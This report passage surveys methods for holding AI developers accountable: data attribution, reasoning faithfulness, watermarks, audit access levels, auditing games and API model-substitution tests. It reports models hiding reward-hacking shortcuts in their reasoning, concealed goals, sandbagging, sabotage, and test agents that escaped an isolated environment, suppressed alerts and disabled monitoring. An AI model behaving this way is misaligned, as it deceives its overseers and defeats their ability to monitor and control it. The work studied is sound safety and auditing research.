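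A high score can still mislead someone looking for a single source. If thousands of web pages state that Canberra is the capital of Australia, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each page would correctly get an influence close to zero, even though the model learned the fact from them collectively. The score also measures how good the predictions are for large groups of documents, which is different from identifying the one document that mattered most.

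The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) instead scores attribution methods on three jobs people might use them for: choosing useful training data, filtering out toxic or biased text, and finding the training documents behind a factual statement. No method was best at all three, and simple baselines that do not estimate influence were sometimes good enough. The results also changed with the design of the evaluation. In earlier tests, the correct document often shared wording with the output, so a method could find it by matching words. An evaluator should therefore choose a method for the job at hand and compare it with a simple text search before adopting anything more complicated.

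Text search is useful as long as people do not assume that a matching document influenced the output. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match a model's answer word for word. It highlights the longer and more distinctive matches and shows the documents that contain them, usually within seconds, so the user can read each phrase in context.

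But a match does not establish that a document caused the output. A common saying may appear in thousands of documents, and the model might have produced it without the matched one. Conversely, if a model learned a fact from a French article and states it in English, a word-for-word search will miss the article, even though removing it from training might have changed the answer. Matching text may be what matters for a claim of copying, but it is weak evidence that a work shaped an answer.

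Both approaches require access to the training documents. Estimating influence usually also requires the model's weights, and computing the linear datamodeling score requires training new models. OLMoTrace is possible because the institute publishes its training data, which most large developers keep secret. A developer could run the analysis itself, but others would have to trust that it had searched all of its training data.

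### Written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before answering. Sun and colleagues said this makes models more transparent by showing the steps and rationale behind their conclusions. That is true only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually determined the answer. A fluent explanation can leave out the real cause, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone.

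Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a test of whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. The researchers first ask a multiple-choice question normally, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. A model that switched to the hinted answer on 40 questions and acknowledged the hint on 10 of them would score 25%.

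That was the average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek R1 scored 39%. Developers have since replaced both models, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method still works on any model whose reasoning is visible. Its main limitation is that it covers only the kind of influence the researchers planted. A model's reasoning might always mention a professor's hint when the model follows it, yet leave out a stereotype that affected the answer. Models can also often answer the test questions without working through the steps. The reasoning may be more informative on tasks that a model can't do without writing the steps down.

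Training can make reasoning less faithful. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of getting a good grade without properly solving the task, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

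Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving better. Google could tell that it was not because it also had the solutions, which provided evidence of shortcuts independent of the model's own account. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. But this evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so 36.4% is not a measurement of Gemini 4 Argon.

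A penalty can have a similar effect without targeting the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with a common penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The model learned to take shortcuts while its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Faithfulness can therefore change during training, so a developer would need to measure it again after further training.

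When Anthropic's researchers investigate why a model misbehaved, they read its reasoning cautiously because it may not reflect what caused the behaviour. They also examine what alternatives the model had and how its behaviour changes in similar runs or when they alter part of the set-up. This takes more work than reading a transcript, but it provides independent evidence that the transcript lacks.

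### Watermarks

COMPL-AI used watermark detection, which identifies the system that generated a text, as its proxy for traceability. In the method that Sun and colleagues describe, the generator uses a secret rule at each step to divide its vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens (words or parts of words), and makes the green ones slightly more likely. A detector with the same rule counts the green tokens and calculates z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p)), where g is the number of green tokens, T is the total and p is the share expected by chance. If 130 of 200 tokens are green and p is 0.5, z is 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high less than once in 50,000 times, but a university that screened a million essays could still expect to accuse about a dozen students wrongly. The evidence is weaker for shorter texts. In a 40-token message, the same 65% share of green tokens gives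 a z of only 1.9. A low score does not show that a person wrote the text, because it could come from a model with no watermark. Sun and colleagues argue that tracing text to its source promotes accountability, but the watermark identifies only the generator. If a fake news story carries one, an investigator still has to find out who requested the story, who published it and whether the developer should have prevented it.

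## Auditing models and holding companies to account

An investigator judging whether a developer should have prevented a harm needs to know what the developer tested, what it found and who approved the release. The model's output contains almost none of this. In an audit, someone outside the team that built the model examines the model or the company against stated criteria. An audit can cover internal decisions only if the company opens its records.

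### What the auditor examines

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander et al., 2023), written when few standards for LLMs existed, separates audits of governance, models and applications. A governance audit examines a company's procedures, incentives and division of responsibility. A model audit tests what a model can and can't do before anyone adapts it to a particular use. An application audit examines a product built on the model, such as a hospital's chatbot, and continues while people use it.

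A good result at one level is weak evidence about the others. A model might pass every safety test even though the company's managers routinely overrule its safety staff, and the next model could then be much worse. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, for example, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI lab to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. Such a test can show how a model tends to behave, but not whether its developer would delay a release because of the result.

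Mökander and colleagues wanted external auditors at all three levels, since managers may ignore internal auditors or collude with them. They also wanted companies to work closely with the external auditors, because companies hold the records and much of the expertise. They acknowledged that this cooperation raises reasonable doubts about the audit's independence.

### What the auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access can only send queries and read the outputs. This is enough to check many claims about behaviour, such as that a chatbot refuses to recommend drug doses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access, because the outputs are direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice.

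*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains why auditors who can only query a model leave much of its behavior unchecked. They can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, so a model that misbehaves only when it sees a particular phrase will probably pass. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. Auditors also can't tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

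White-box access gives the auditor the model's weights and internal signals, and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access gives only some of this information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access allows a much stronger check when a developer claims that its model lacks some dangerous knowledge, because a model that has only learned to refuse would pass a black-box test but might start answering after a little extra training.

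An auditor can learn little about how the company behaved, even from the full weights. To check claims about training data, internal test results or release decisions, the auditor needs access to the company's code, data and documents, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. Companies may worry about leaks, so Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis they like on a model without being able to copy it, and protecting other material with secure facilities and legal agreements.

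### Independence and levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal led by the auditing institute AVERI, defines four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit supports. Without such levels, this can be hard to judge, because an audit based on three weeks of queries and one based on a year inside a company can both report no serious problems.

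| Level | Typical length | Access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, safety records, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
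| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Most concealment, major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody anticipated |

The level describes the strength of the evidence, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

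A level 2 audit depends heavily on sampling. Suppose a company made 200 safety decisions in a year and broke its own rules in four of them. An auditor who examined 20 at random would have about a 65% chance of missing all four violations, and could then honestly report that every decision in the sample followed the rules.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable, expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year with enough investment, and were uncertain about the other two. They roughly estimated that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A customer who reads that a model passed an independent audit should probably assume the audit was level 1 unless the report gives good reason to think otherwise.

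If a company chooses and pays its auditor, it can look for a more lenient one next time. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors disclose financial ties, work under standard terms, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. From level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. The transparency index requires much less, since a company can earn its point for pre-release review by using an internal body.

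### Testing the audit method

An audit that finds nothing is reassuring only if the method would have found a problem had there been one. To test this, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can check the auditors' findings against a known answer, which a real audit doesn't have.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave this task to four teams of people, using a model trained to pursue a goal and conceal it. Three teams found the goal. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and none of them can repeat the audit once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that can repeat the same audit many times. It succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when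 the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the test much broader in *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, such as always flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. Using all four combinations for each behaviour gave them 56 models. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its trained behaviour, and succeeded if any was right.

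The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best additional tool. That tool used a second model to write varied pieces of text, which the model under audit then continued outside the usual chat format. The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the models, averaging 51.3% across all the tools for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest.

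Tools that read the model's internals did worse than the best prompting tools. This is limited evidence against white-box access, because it concerns how well one AI investigator used a particular set of tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes had relevant evidence but failed to interpret it, so auditors need skill to use the additional checks that more access allows. In Anthropic's experiment, by contrast, tools for reading internals and searching the training data were key to finding the hidden goal.

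AuditBench also makes the investigator's task easier, because every model has a planted behaviour and only one of ten guesses has to be right. Its success rates therefore do not measure how often the same investigator would report a planted behaviour in a normal model.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include normal models. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they concealed an ability during a test. A second team had 160 hours of working time to identify those two. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three normal models. When the team could train the models further, it classified two correctly, still fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from flipping a coin. The extra training recovered the hidden abilities but sometimes improved normal models too, so it may be more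 useful for getting an accurate test score than for identifying sandbaggers.

Auditors did much better in an easier game at Anthropic. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human researcher reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summary and average scores identified only one saboteur, because only a few of the thousands of conversations contained clear evidence. An auditor who receives only a company's summary could easily miss such evidence.

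### Why a planted behaviour may be easier to find

Researchers usually plant a behaviour in a model by training it briefly on that behaviour alone. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 such models with the originals and found that the training left clear signs of its purpose in the models' activations, even when they processed unrelated text. Ordinary training mixes many goals and kinds of data, so it would probably leave much weaker and more scattered signs. In most of these auditing games, the auditors also know that there is something to find.

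Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that the training used to plant behaviours often damages a model's general abilities. One model that learned to answer only yes or no could not explain its decisions when asked. Across 19 models with planted quirks, one common tool for reading model internals worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Since the error can go in either direction, these games are more useful for comparing audit methods than for estimating the chance that a real audit would catch a real problem.

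### Checking which model an API serves

Even a good audit is of little use to a customer who unknowingly gets a different model from the one audited. Many businesses use models through an API, a connection that lets their software send requests to a provider's computers. The provider can save money by compressing the model or substituting a cheaper one, and the customer sees only the answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, check this from outside. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are. Similarity here is the share of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy:

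MMD = average similarity within the trusted sample + average similarity within the API sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

If both samples come from the same model, answers from different samples resemble each other about as much as answers from the same sample, and the result is close to zero. Average similarities of 0.30 and 0.34 within the two samples and 0.22 between them would give a result of 0.20. To check whether a result that large could be due to chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers into two new groups and count how often the result is at least as large.

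In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a particular Llama model from a particular provider, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The test cannot identify the cause of a difference, which could be compression, a watermark or a mistake in the settings. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection, and its code is published so that others can repeat the test.

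The developers of closed models don't publish weights, so a tester has to compare a reseller's output with that of the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers whose services had been used in 187 research papers. The researchers sent 24 endpoints questions that different models tend to answer differently. For 11 endpoints, the answers best matched a model other than the one advertised. Two resellers sold a "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4, a cheaper open model.

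Zhang and colleagues also ran both methods on endpoints they had set up themselves, so they knew which model each one ran. Their question set wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged about 5% and missed about 19%, so passing it is fairly weak evidence that the provider is honest. A model can also match the real one's identity but perform worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the real model at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% on Google's API.

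Honest providers can fail these tests too. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, warn that instructions a provider adds to every request can change a model's text enough to cause a false accusation. They instead test which software tools the model chooses to use. This caught every substitution in 630 pairs of models, with a false alarm rate of 7% when the provider had added instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for legitimate differences in how providers run a model. It stayed within its limit on false alarms at all 26 honest endpoints, and it needed only a few hundred requests to detect a provider that substituted another model 10% of the time.

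A model can also change without anyone substituting it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider's routine operations can break the link between a name and a model even though the provider still considers it the same model. An audit report should therefore give the exact version and the dates of testing. At level 2, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors confirm that customers are getting the model the auditors examined.

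### Scoring companies on their promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House about how they would develop AI. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned these into a scoring rubric. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, all scored at least 60%.

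These percentages are less precise than they look. The commitments are often vague, so a scorer has to decide what counts as keeping them. The White House also created no mechanism to monitor the companies or tell the public what they had done, and it is highly uncertain from public information what they did. A company could score badly because it broke a promise or because it kept one without publishing the evidence, so Apple's 13% is better evidence of how little an outsider can confirm than of how many promises Apple broke.

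### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The case can be compared with Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum that can question it, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences.

| Element | In this case | Had it happened by December 5, 2026? |
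|---|---|---|
| Actor | OpenAI, which built and ran the agents | Yes |
| Forum | A California court, and possibly the European Commission | The court has a case; the Commission reportedly plans an investigation |
| Account | OpenAI's public reports and statements | Partly |
| Judgement | A court ruling or Commission decision | None reported |
| Consequence | A court order, loss of profits or a fine | None reported |

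In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the incident on July 21. The company says it has since published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The evaluator METR investigated separately and found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. All of these agents worked for one company, which makes responsibility easier to assign than when several firms build on one another's models. A forum can examine METR's findings, but METR cannot order OpenAI to do anything.

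California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". Bonta also calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive, and wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The court has yet to rule on these allegations.

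In *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI". The company says every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it does not address whether OpenAI's own safeguards were adequate. It also resembles the excuse about bugs that Nissenbaum described.

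Some of the state's evidence came from OpenAI. Boone reports that Bonta cited the company's disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Without those publications, the state would have had less to question the company about. But if candid reports mainly help a company's opponents in court, companies may publish fewer of them. That is one reason to give auditors access that does not depend on what a company chooses to disclose.

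The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its market access, and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

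The Commission may first have to establish that the law applies, because the break-in took place before its powers took effect and the agents were part of a test, not a product on sale. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). If they are right, the Commission could inspect the models OpenAI sells but not the kind of testing that led to the break-in.
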